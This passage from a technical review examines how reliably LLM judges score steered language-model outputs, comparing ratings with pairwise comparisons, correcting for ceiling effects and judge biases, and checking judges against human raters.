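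Pairwise comparison worked less well for choosing among four answers. When GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs for each of 100 prompts, its choices captured 12.3 per cent of the possible improvement over a random pick, while its ratings of the individual answers captured 26.2 per cent. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's comparisons captured 68.6 per cent and its ratings 79.8 per cent. These samples are small, and GPT-5's ratings had captured only 21 per cent in the main study, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the results show that avoiding ties doesn't guarantee a better choice. Similarly, averaging five ratings of each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent but raised accuracy only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent.

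Huang and Zhou's results suggest a different explanation for the apparent advantage of comparisons. GPT-4o-mini rated each abstract in their balanced sample of 232 papers from 1 to 10 and also compared abstracts in pairs, and Huang and Zhou computed Elo scores from the comparisons. The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 for ratings and 0.41 for Elo. But the ratings took only five distinct values, and 87 papers shared the highest. With a score of 6 as the pass mark, only 4.3 per cent of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6 failed on their ratings, compared with 66.4 per cent on their Elo scores.

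A judge can rank papers correctly and still pass the wrong ones, because pass decisions depend on where the scores lie as well as on their order. If four papers deserve 3, 5, 7 and 9 and a judge gives them 7.0, 7.2, 7.6 and 8.0, the order is perfect, but all four pass at a mark of 6 when only the last two should. Raising the pass mark to 7.4 corrects every decision without changing any score.

Huang and Zhou did this on a much larger scale, with 8,655 submissions. They gave each method its own pass mark, chosen so that it rejected 59.5 per cent of papers, the same share as the human scores did. Cohen's kappa for the ratings rose from 0.004 to 0.112, ahead of Elo's 0.079, at about a quarter of the cost. The comparisons had therefore placed scores better relative to the pass mark without ordering the papers better, and some of that improvement came from stretching the Elo scores to fill the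 range from 1 to 10. On the smaller sample, with the same number of calls, ratings also ordered the papers better than comparisons did, and the average of five ratings had a rank correlation of 0.48. Neither method was good enough to use, since rejecting every paper would have been more accurate. Huang and Zhou also note that a Bradley–Terry fit would have made better use of the comparisons than their Elo updates did.

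The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they involved different tasks. Each of Landesberg's 3,662 pairs consisted of two answers to the same prompt that a single rating had failed to separate, and comparisons add the most in such cases. Huang and Zhou ordered thousands of different papers, and for the full set they averaged three ratings per paper, which breaks many ties. Comparisons may well help when choosing a steering strength for one concept from a handful of outputs, since that resembles the first task. Ranking steering methods over hundreds of concepts is closer to the second, so ratings will probably be enough.

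Placement matters for any steering benchmark that counts outputs above a fixed threshold. If success requires a 2 for fluency, 77 per cent of the answers in the human study pass with human judges and roughly 40 per cent pass with the LLM judge.

### Harder tests, finer scales and selective comparisons

Preventing a ceiling is better than correcting for one. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study from medicine, recommends choosing an instrument without a ceiling where possible because the inference is then simpler. In steering evaluations, a harder test can help prevent a ceiling. Xenos and colleagues extended their evaluation to conversations of 20 turns and counted the replies that the LLM judge scored at least 1 for fluency. At the start, 98 per cent of replies reached that score with their method and 65 per cent with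 difference of means. By the end, the figures were 83 and 13 per cent, so the gap had grown from 33 to 70 points. The longer test also measures whether fluency lasts, which is slightly different from what the shorter test measures.

Adding obviously bad outputs only makes a judge look better. When Landesberg included deliberately unhelpful answers, the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the reference scores rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 had become no better at telling similar answers apart.

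More grades help if the judge can tell the texts apart. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve models rate pairs of answers on scales of 1–5 and 1–10, then checked the ratings against GPT-4's preferences. These are the results for two of them:

| Judge and scale | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
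| Llama3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Most of the ties broken by the finer scale were resolved correctly for Llama, but only about half were for InternLM, where the finer scale replaced ties with guesses. A finer scale can also reduce agreement with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest match between LLM and human scores on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on 0–10. The new grades also have to separate answers that now share the most common score. When 77 per cent of answers already have a 2 for fluency, splitting 0 and 1 more finely changes little, and the scale needs a 3 for prose that is better than error-free.

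Expected scores can't break a tie once the judge is certain that both outputs deserve the top grade. A researcher can then run pairwise comparisons on just the outputs that share the top score. If five of AxBench's 14 steering strengths tie for first place, ten comparisons are enough to order them, versus 91 for all 14. The comparison question should be about the attribute on which the outputs tied. Including outputs one grade lower is sensible, because otherwise a good output with one unlucky rating would be left out.

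Pairwise comparisons can also end in ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), LLM judges comparing passages for their relevance to a search query declared ties in about 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When they did choose a passage, every model was right more than 85 per cent of the time. Removing the option to tie might recover some of the lost distinctions, but the forced choices could be less accurate, because the tied pairs may have been the hardest to judge.

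### Models for censored and ordinal scores

Statistical models can partly correct for ceiling effects in ratings that have already been collected. The Tobit model treats a ceiling as censoring. It assumes that each text has an unobserved quality z, and that the rating y equals z when z is below the maximum c and equals c otherwise.

y = z if z < c, and y = c if z ≥ c

The Tobit model assumes that the underlying score z follows a bell curve and uses the ratings below the maximum to estimate the part that the scale cut off. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8 per cent of the 4,059 mood ratings after class were at the maximum of 7. Each extra point of mood before class was associated with 0.28 more points afterwards in an ordinary model, and 0.63 more in the Tobit model. The same correction could apply to steered text rated from 0 to 100, but the result relies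 on the assumed shape of the curve above the ceiling, where there are no data to check it.

Ordinal models work better for scales with only a few grades. Suppose 77 per cent of one method's answers and 90 per cent of another's get the top score for fluency. If the quality of both follows bell curves with the same spread, the threshold for a top score is 0.74 standard deviations below the first method's average and 1.28 below the second's. So the methods differ by 0.54 standard deviations, even though most of their answers have the same rating.

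The model in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, called the many-facet Rasch model, also allows for strict judges and hard prompts:

ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the quality of the method, δ the difficulty of the prompt, α the severity of the judge and τ_k the threshold for grade k. If θ − δ − τ₂ is 1.2, then among answers that don't get a 0, a judge with α = 0 gives a 2 to 77 per cent and a judge with α = 1.6 gives a 2 to 40 per cent. These are roughly the shares for people and the LLM judge, respectively, in the human study, so one severity term could explain the gap in their top scores, but not disagreements about which answers are more fluent.

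*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a related model to examine a single judge. The model has a separate set of thresholds for each version of the judge's prompt, such as a paraphrase or a version with a typo. If harmless changes to the prompt move the thresholds, the grades partly reflect the prompt's wording.

All these models estimate averages by combining many ratings. They can't be used to tell which of two recipes is more about the sea if every judge gave both a 2 on the same prompt. Landesberg similarly argues that recalibrating scores can't restore a distinction the judge never recorded.

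## Judge bias in ratings and in comparisons

Comparisons can recover small differences between texts that ratings miss. But a judge that notices small differences may also notice irrelevant ones, such as a more confident tone, and let them decide the result. Some researchers therefore consider ratings the safer format. Four biases matter most here:

| Bias | What happens | Test | Usual correction |
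|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The judge favours a text because of where it appears | Show each pair in both orders | Average the two orders, or randomise them |
| Length | The judge favours longer or more elaborate text with the same content | Compare plain and elaborate versions of one text | Adjust the scores for length |
| Self-preference | The judge favours its own output more than its quality deserves | Compare its votes for its own bad answers with its votes for equally bad answers by a similar model | Use a judge from another model family |
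| Halo | The judge's view of one attribute colours its rating of another | Check whether the ratings correlate more than real quality explains | Rate each attribute in a separate call |

The test for self-preference comes from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which points out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard.

A judge can show position bias even when it rates one text alone, because a rating prompt usually lists the grades. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour certain places in that list. They reordered five grades so that each appeared equally often in every place, so an unbiased judge would pick each place 20 per cent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4 per cent of the time and the first 11.5 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite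 bias, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. For most judges the bias was weakest on scales with three or five grades, so AxBench's 0–2 scale should be less prone to it. Averaging ratings over a few random orders of the grades helps when the bias is strong.

### Three distractors and two formats

The main evidence for preferring ratings comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a distractor as a feature that changes a response without changing how well it meets the judge's criterion. It tests assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (a flattering, overly agreeable tone).

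The judges were four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion. Each judge compared the responses in a pair in both orders and could choose a tie. It also rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and Tripathi and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it.

One dataset was MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers to open-ended questions. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model add a distractor to the losing answer without changing its facts or correcting its errors. If the rewritten answer now won, the preference had flipped:

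| Distractor | Flips in ratings | Flips in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolixity | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Larger judges weren't reliably better. Llama-3.3-70B flipped in 37.8 per cent of comparisons, against 32.8 per cent for its 3-billion-parameter relative.

The other dataset had 400 prompts, each with a question and three format rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had instructions to consider only the format, so two responses that both obeyed every rule should have tied. In these cases, the judges' ratings tied 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but their comparisons tied only 2 to 7 per cent of the time.

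Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots on MT-Bench more assertive. These chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, but much less in one based on ratings.

### Robust, or merely blunt?

These figures are less decisive than they look, because a scale too coarse to show a small real difference will also fail to show the effect of a distractor. Suppose a judge's underlying impressions of two recipes are 5.1 and 5.3 on the 1–7 scale, and a confident tone raises the weaker one from 5.1 to 5.4. A pairwise comparison would then flip. But if the judge rates in whole numbers, both recipes get a 5 before and after the change, so the ratings show neither the distractor's effect nor the original difference between the recipes.

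Something like this probably happened in the study. Probability-weighted scores almost never tie, so ties in 85 to 93 per cent of cases suggest that Tripathi and colleagues rounded them. The responses that obeyed every format rule also deserved a 7, the top score, so a distractor could not raise their scores. Some of the flips on MT-Bench may have been reasonable, because a capable model had rewritten answers by much weaker ones and a judge of overall quality could fairly reward better prose.

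To tell whether ratings are robust or just insensitive, researchers have to add a real difference in quality and check that the ratings detect it. For each prompt, Tripathi and colleagues generated one response that obeyed all three format rules and others that broke one, two or three. They then made the faulty responses more assertive and left the good one unchanged.

Without the added assertiveness, the two large judges usually favoured the good response in both ratings and comparisons, especially when the faulty response broke more rules. Adding assertiveness made comparisons much less accurate when the faulty response broke one or two rules, but the accuracy of ratings stayed stable.

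This is good evidence for ratings. They were lower for responses that broke the rules, whether or not the tone was confident, so they weren't merely insensitive. The faults also kept responses below the top grade, so a distractor had room to raise their scores. But a broken format rule is a large, clear fault, and this experiment used only one distractor. We can learn little from it about two recipes that differ slightly in how much they evoke the sea. For differences that small, Landesberg found that comparisons often recovered the right order where ratings tied.

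A more informative test would measure how large a difference in real quality a distractor can outweigh in each format. In a steering study, researchers could give a confident tone to the recipe with less sea content, then increase the difference in sea content until the judge chose correctly again.

### Winners that change on repetition

Critics also say that comparisons are unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times in random order. Each judge also rated every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, and their average ratings were 9.3 and 9.4.

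The flip rate is the share of the 50 comparisons that disagree with the most common verdict. It averaged 13.6 per cent, but the median was 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other. Most of the instability came from a minority of questions, and for each judge eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20 per cent. The highest was 56 per cent. Rates above 50 per cent are possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

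The average ratings of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge rated one set of answers significantly higher. Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can produce a winner even when the difference is weak or non-existent. This is a fair warning about single verdicts, but a 60 per cent preference for one answer over repeated comparisons indicates a small difference, and a Bradley–Terry model would treat it as one. Both answers were also rated so near the top of the scale that the ratings may have understated the difference.

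The ratings were also noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across repeated ratings of the same answer. If two answers truly differ by 0.36 points, single ratings with that much noise would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, ignoring ties. Averaging repeated judgments reduces this noise in both formats. In this study, a majority vote over 11 comparisons matched the verdict from all 50 in 95 per cent of cases on average.

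Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the models. Position bias could also cause them, since a judge that favours one position will change its verdict when the answers swap places.

GPT-4o-mini favoured "response A" on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a preference for the first answer. But GPT-4o-mini had also written response A, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

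### When steering supplies the distractor

Steering can introduce distractors by changing a text's tone, vocabulary and rhythm along with the target attribute. It also produces faults that ordinary chatbot answers rarely have, and a judge can treat these faults as evidence about the target attribute.

A judge may lower the concept score because the concept seems out of place. AxBench's top grade requires natural integration, and under its prompt, which Xenos and colleagues reprint, the judge must also write an explanation "noting any minimal or awkward incorporations" before giving the rating. This draws the judge's attention to clumsy writing, so a recipe with an awkward sentence about waves could lose marks for both concept and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses grades that describe only whether the concept is absent, partly expressed or clearly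 expressed.

Repetition can instead raise the concept score, because a judge that counts references to the concept will reward it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found that steering methods that succeeded in adding a concept lost much of their fluency, partly because their outputs were repetitive.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) avoids rewarding gibberish by having the judge label each output as normal, related to the target or corrupted. These labels matched a human annotator's in 94 per cent of cases, but they don't measure how strongly a readable answer expresses the concept.

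The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number, is a quick check for repetition. It is 0.78 for the medium-strength bread recipe and 0.30 for the high-strength one, which has six different words among its 20. Macocco and colleagues found that it followed fluency scores more closely than perplexity did. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so repetitive text, which is easy to predict, can get a good score.

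Judges can also mistake loosely related words for the target concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) steered a small Gemma model towards "evil" and used a larger Gemma model to judge whether the concept was present. The judge wrongly accepted outputs containing words such as "cold" and "sad", so the concept seemed to appear at steering strengths where the model had barely begun to express it. The researchers had to revise the judge's prompt.

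The judge's instructions can change which steering method wins. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares two methods on 50 items under three phrasings of the instructions. One method won 40, 48 and 66 per cent of the items, so a researcher who used only the first phrasing could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only the last.

A style that steering happens to add is harder to detect. Yang and colleagues include a helpful control, a steering vector made from training examples with shuffled labels. If this vector raises the concept score, the increase probably comes from general side effects or from the judge. The control can't reveal a style that only the real vector adds. To test for one, researchers could rewrite an unsteered answer in the steered style, leaving out the target concept, and score the result.

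### Halo between criteria

The most direct evidence on halo comes from student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies in a single call. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so correlated scores don't prove halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The correlation between these differences across competencies averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 depending on the judge.

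Sunkavalli then had six cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This supports AxBench's use of separate calls. Separate calls also remove a bias caused by the order of criteria in a prompt. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that reordering the criteria moved the average score on one of them by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

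Replacing LLM judges with people may not reduce halo. On two sets of English essays that trained people had also scored, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the estimates change considerably with the statistical calibration.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) partially checks its judge's scores for steered text against human ratings. Fifteen people rated the quality of analogies in 90 items from three models without knowing how the researchers had produced each item. Their ratings correlated at 0.66 with the judge's scores for analogy quality, about twice as strongly as with its scores for fluency or instruction-following. The judge's analogy scores therefore did not simply measure fluency, although some halo effect could remain.

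### Judges released in 2026

Tripathi and colleagues used judges from 2024, so newer models might be less easily distracted. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, with every pair in both orders. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 per cent. The bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from 2025, had the largest bias, at 19.2 points. Its test–retest reliability was 0.992, so repeating a comparison in the same order would not have exposed this bias.

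The size of the bias also depends on the task and the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points in that study. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Haiku chose whichever text came second in 794 of the 908 comparisons of news summaries where swapping the texts affected its verdict. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second text there, whereas Yagubyan reported that it favoured the first. Researchers should therefore test a judge with their own prompt and texts.

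Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such tests make judges look worse than they are. Judges are inconsistent mostly on texts of nearly equal quality, where errors have little effect on the accuracy of the overall ranking. This is reassuring when ranking many steering methods, but less so when choosing between neighbouring steering strengths, where most pairs are close in quality.

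Position bias is at least easy to correct, because the same pair can appear in both orders. Length bias is harder. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, add both biases to the Bradley–Terry model:

ln [P(a beats b) / P(b beats a)] = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

Here θ is the quality of a text, x is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, c is the bias towards elaborate text, and κ is the bias towards the text that comes first. Raising the quality of every elaborate text by one unit and lowering c by one unit leaves every prediction unchanged. So we can't tell from the comparisons alone, however many we collect, whether elaborate texts win because they are better or because the judge favours elaboration.

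Writing the same content in both styles solves this. The two versions have the same quality, so θ cancels out and comparing them reveals c. For steering, researchers could write a plain and an ornate version of each bread recipe, with the same amount of sea-related content in both.

In controlled tests of 15 judges, elaborate wording strongly influenced several cheap models but had little effect on most of the strongest. When the content was equal, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborate version. Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no bias, though in only one set of texts. On news summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, correcting for length reduced the share of the best items that the judge identified from 52 to 43 per cent.

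Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. Their measure evidently failed to detect a preference that appeared in the controlled pairs, so a low correlation is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased.

The evidence on self-preference conflicts. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports it in every judge tested on medical answers, most strongly in the two GPT models. One of them, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7 per cent of their competitors, yet its rubric scores for those answers were 0.75 points lower than expected from the other judges' scores. A strict judge's preference for its own answers can therefore appear in its rankings but not in its ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that apparent self-preference among ten judges, including GPT-5.5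 and Claude Opus 4.7, disappeared after controlling for other differences.

Self-preference probably matters less in steering studies, because the competing methods usually steer the same model. It could still distort comparisons with prompting. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues recount one explanation for self-preference, that judges favour text they find predictable. Prompted text may be more predictable than text from a model with altered activations, which would give prompting an advantage unrelated to the target.

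None of these newer studies repeats the central experiment of Tripathi and colleagues by having current judges both rate and compare the same texts, with and without distractors. The strongest judges' low length bias suggests that the gap between ratings and comparisons may have narrowed, but it doesn't show how those judges respond to assertiveness, sycophancy or the odd style of a steered recipe.

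## How far LLM judges can stand in for people

Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by checking whether people agree with its scores. But people disagree with one another, and a judge can match them on overall patterns while failing on individual outputs. It might rank steering methods as people do, or follow the average effect of stronger steering, and still be unable to tell which of two recipes is more sea-themed.

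### What 190 readers saw in steered text

Diallo and colleagues ran the largest study of how people perceive steered text. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, using 19 prompts such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea". The 190 participants first had to identify the dominant emotion in at least three of five test passages. Each participant then read the 48 texts for one prompt, so each text had ten raters. They rated each text for the six emotions and for comprehensibility, on a scale from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1.

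Steering worked best for disgust and fear:

| Strength | Perceived disgust, steered to disgust | Comprehensibility | Perceived fear, steered to fear | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10, sadness from 1.35 to 3.54 and joy from 2.57 to 3.83. Surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18, so steering towards it failed.

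Diallo and colleagues conclude that steering strengths up to about 0.15 amplify the target emotion while keeping the text comprehensible. That is true, but at 0.15 readers still rated disgust and fear at only about 2 out of 7. Raising the strength to 0.25 nearly doubled perceived fear and lowered comprehensibility by about half a point, a trade-off many users might accept.

The averages over all participants were steady. Each person saw the same unsteered text six times, once for each target emotion, and its average joy rating stayed between 2.39 and 2.57. But each average covers only 19 texts, one per prompt, so it is weaker evidence of how steering would work on other prompts.

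### How many people make a standard

Individual ratings were much less steady than the averages. Diallo and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts and not from who rated them:

| Emotion | One rater | Average of ten raters |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Joy | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Fear | 0.36 | 0.81 |
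| Anger | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Sadness | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Surprise | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The abstract describes reliability as high, with a range of 0.71 to 0.87. That range is for ratings averaged over ten people, and it excludes ratings of surprise. Steering barely changed how surprising the texts were, which left raters little to agree on, so the low reliability for surprise doesn't show that they were careless.

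Averaging helps because different people's errors partly cancel. If one rater has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For anger, r is 0.33, so reaching 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.67 / (0.33 × 0.2) = 8.1 raters, which rounds up to nine. For surprise, it would take 76.

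For ten raters, the formula predicts 0.83 for anger, slightly above the reported 0.79. A small gap is expected because Diallo and colleagues calculated reliability for each prompt and then averaged the results, and the formula's curve flattens as r grows. The formula fits almost exactly in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026), where about 80 people rated the fluency of English learners, with a reliability of 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the whole group.

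These values also limit how well any judge can appear to do, because even a perfect judge can correlate with human scores only up to the square root of those scores' reliability. For anger, that limit is about 0.57 against one person and 0.89 against the average of ten. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore be impressive against a single rater's anger scores but not against the ten-person average.

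### A correlation between averages

Diallo and colleagues also scored the emotions with DistilRoBERTa, a small classifier that picks the right emotion 66 per cent of the time on a standard test. For each emotion, they correlated people's average ratings with the classifier's average scores across steering strengths. The correlations were above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise. The study's headline figure, 0.776, is the mean of these six correlations.

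Each of these correlations is calculated from only eight points, and any two measures that rise with steering strength will correlate strongly over so few. Suppose that strength explains a third of the variation between single texts in both people's ratings and the classifier's scores, and that the remaining variation in the two is unrelated. The ratings and scores would then correlate at 0.33 across single texts, and not at all among texts steered at the same strength. Yet averages over 19 texts at each strength would correlate at about 0.90, which is also the mean correlation for the five emotions that steering did change. The real classifier may do better on single texts, but a correlation between averages can't show whether it does.

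The value of 0.776 also concerns emotion, although the abstract presents it as agreement on quality and concludes that automatic scoring can stand in for perceived quality. The steered model itself rated comprehensibility, and its ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength as people's ratings did. The evidence for that match comes from plotted curves, not from the 0.776.

Even for emotion, people and the classifier differed in ways that the correlation doesn't show. At the highest strength, the classifier's scores for disgust, fear and joy were close to their maximum of 1, while people's average ratings never reached 5 out of 7. People also perceived emotions related to the target. Steering towards anger raised perceived disgust from 0.70 to 2.68, not far below perceived anger. Steering towards disgust raised perceived anger from 1.00 to 3.09 at a strength of 0.30.

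The classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed flat or fell, partly because its scores are probabilities that add up to 1, so one emotion can rise only if others fall. People rated each emotion on a separate scale. Under steering towards anger, the classifier's disgust score rose to just over 0.5 and its anger score to only about 0.2, so it largely replaced anger with disgust, whereas readers perceived both.

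### Human checks in steering papers

Most steering papers that use an LLM judge compare it with people on a much smaller scale. *PERSONA* (2026) steers personality traits, *MetaSteer* (2026) adapts the steering to each prompt, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) steers diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Yang and colleagues describe the check of AxBench's judge.

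| Source of the figures | Texts | People | What they judged | Agreement with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 600 | 3 | Under-steered, successful or over-steered | Kappa 0.83 |
| *PERSONA* | 200 | 3 | Strength of a trait, 1–5 | Correlation 0.91 |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | 100 | 2 | Sentiment | 99% |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | 100 | 2 | Fluency, 1–5 | 73% |
| *MetaSteer* | 50 | 1 | Steered outputs from two earlier methods' set-ups | Intraclass correlation about 0.70 |
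| Yang and colleagues, on AxBench | 30 | 5 | AxBench's 0–2 ratings | Correlation 0.58 |

These figures aren't comparable. Fan and colleagues' categories are coarse, and a row of emojis is easy to recognise as over-steered. *PERSONA* uses responses chosen to cover the full range of each trait, which raises a correlation just as adding obviously bad answers would. *MetaSteer* has only one annotator, so when the judge and the annotator disagree, we can't tell which is wrong.

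The judge in *Steering Without Breaking* was reliable for very good and very bad prose, but agreed with people on only 55 per cent of texts with the middle fluency score. This makes it less suitable for choosing a steering strength, because fluency has often only begun to decline at the useful strengths.

AxBench's judge correlated with people at 0.58, about the same as the five people correlated with one another (0.57). So although 0.58 looks like the weakest result, the judge was about as good as one more person if their errors were independent. Dividing 0.58 by the square root of 0.57 gives an estimated correlation of 0.77 between the judge and the average rating of a very large group. The average of the five people would have reached about 0.93 on the same measure. The estimate for the judge is rough, since a correlation of 0.58 measured on 30 texts has a 95 per cent interval from about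 0.28 to 0.78.

Checking an LLM judge against another LLM is a poor substitute for checking it against people. Fan and colleagues used the small model GPT-5-nano as their judge, and its labels agreed more with people's labels than with those of the much stronger GPT-5.5 (kappa 0.74). In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, annotators and judges chose between two answers, and the judge's kappa was 0.51 with people and 0.39 with another LLM judge.

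Some checks of LLM judges against people compare only the average scores for each method. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten annotators rated answers to 50 prompts from two steering methods and an unsteered model, and their average ratings followed the same trend as the LLM judge's. This is modest evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three methods agree one time in six. The matching order of five conditions in the human study by Xenos and colleagues is stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only one time in 120. Agreement on averages may be enough for a researcher who only needs to choose a method.

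### When a judge seems to beat people

Researchers often measure how well an LLM judge agrees with the average human score, then compare that with how well individual people agree with one another. This favours the judge, because an average has less noise than a single person's score.

If ten raters each have a reliability of 0.33, any two of them correlate at 0.33, but one of them correlates at about 0.52 with the average of the other nine. An LLM judge that correlates at 0.45 with the average therefore does worse than an ordinary person, although it seems to do better if its 0.45 is compared with the 0.33 between two raters.

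*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the fairer comparison by holding out each person in turn and scoring that person against the rest. The paper reanalyses three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, descriptions of code changes and code readability. The best LLM judge from each original study scored below the held-out person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

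The judges sometimes still seemed to do better than people on items that people disputed, but He and colleagues showed that selection can produce this result. Choosing items because these particular raters disagreed about them lowers the raters' agreement but doesn't restrict the judge in the same way. When they put a person in the judge's place, that person gained the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries. Disputed items were common, with six raters differing by at least two points on a 0–4 scale for nearly half of the descriptions of code changes.

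Matching one person can also be a low standard. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) expresses a judge's accuracy as the number of people whose average would do equally well. GPT-5 tracked the group average better than 29 of 36 individual raters did, but it was only about as accurate as the average of two people. With the reliability that Diallo and colleagues found for anger, the average of two raters would have a reliability of 0.50, below the usual target of 0.8. Averaging several LLM judges helped only slightly, probably because they make similar mistakes. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes independent errors, so it would overstate the benefit of adding more LLM judges.

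Noise in human ratings can also make a judge look more biased than it is. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three LLM judges rated the behaviour of 25 models. The judges' average ratings of each model's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras takes this as a sign of the judges' known bias towards length. But the human verbosity averages had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that noise, by dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, gives a correlation of 0.79, so with enough raters, people's ratings might have followed word count almost as closely as the judges' did.

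### Two psychometric tests of judges

Most of the checks above use one number to describe how closely a judge agrees with people. Psychometric models can separate differences in how raters use a scale from differences in how they order the texts.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats the quality of each text as an unobserved number θ. The probability that text j gets at least grade k is

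P(grade ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ_j − b_k))

Here b_k is the threshold for grade k, and a is the discrimination, or how sharply the grades respond to quality. The model yields one set of qualities from a judge's ratings and another from people's. The discrimination ratio then compares how far apart the best-rated and worst-rated texts lie:

ratio = (median θ at the judge's top grade − median θ at its bottom grade) / (the same distance for people)

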